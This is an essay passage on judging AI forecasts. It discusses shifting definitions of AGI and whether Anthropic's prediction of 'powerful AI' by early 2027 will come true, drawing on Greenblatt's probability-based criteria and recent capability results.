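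That diagnosis doesn't fit everyone who disagrees. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No AI has been shown to do that, and there is no sign of it in employment figures. Someone who has used this definition since 2018 can deny that AGI has arrived without changing their standard. The academics can object that the charter describes an economic effect of intelligence rather than intelligence itself, but that wouldn't show that anyone changed the definition.

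People can change what counts as fulfilling a prediction, making the standard either harder or easier to meet. A sceptic who once said that olympiad gold would require general intelligence raises the standard by now calling it pattern matching. An optimist who predicted that AI would do most jobs by 2026 lowers it by now claiming that olympiad gold proves the prediction right. Both changes may be sincere, but neither the sceptic's old doubts nor the optimist's old date should count as correct.

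### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

One prominent prediction is near its deadline, but people can still settle what it means before they know the result. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027, but its wording varies. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". When the company announced that submission, it cited the essay but used firmer wording, saying "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

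How much a miss would count against Anthropic's prediction depends on how confident the prediction was. Redwood Research's Greenblatt, writing in late 2025, took it to mean about 50%, though he noted that "could" sounds more like 25%. He gave it 6% himself. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the predicted date, the result will favour his forecast over a 50% forecast by a ratio of 0.94 to 0.50, or about 1.9, and over a 25% forecast by about 1.25. If it does arrive, the result will favour Anthropic's forecast by a ratio of about eight if the company meant 50%, or about four if it meant 25%. A miss alone would therefore be weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement, provided the company really meant 50%.

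Amodei's definition is demanding. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt turned this into three abilities that people could check:

- doing all or virtually all AI research and development without human help
- doing virtually all the remote scientific work of any one company, in most fields
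- doing the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously has none of these abilities at the start of July 2027. This standard is generous because it counts the first half of the year as "early 2027" and requires only one of the three abilities to avoid a clear failure. He also allowed that a company might keep its best system to itself, though he expected evidence of it to get out quickly.

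Since Anthropic had given no milestones for 2026, Greenblatt worked backwards from a March 2027 arrival, using a compressed version of *AI 2027*. On that path, AI would make research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and five times as productive by September, and would do nearly all research engineering by December. Greenblatt expected AI to make them about 1.75 times as productive by the end of the year.

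Progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected. He calculated that the existing trend would bring AI to 16-hour software tasks, at a 50% success rate, by the end of 2026. According to Anthropic's mid-2026 report, METR had already measured at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. But the report also says that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals in engineering and research. Greenblatt may have underestimated the pace of progress, and Anthropic may have overestimated it.

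Recent results in mathematics could lead people to claim too early that Amodei's prediction of powerful AI has come true. Proving unsolved theorems is one of his examples of what powerful AI can do, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. But his next example is writing extremely good novels, and his definition covers most fields, so mathematics alone can't satisfy it.

The hardest result to judge would be a partial one, such as AI that can run AI research by itself in July 2027 but can't do most office jobs. That would be neither a clear failure under Greenblatt's conditions nor a success under Amodei's definition. In 2025, Greenblatt asked anyone who thought he had misread the prediction to correct him. Anthropic can still publish its own reading, which would count as a clarification if it came before the deadline.
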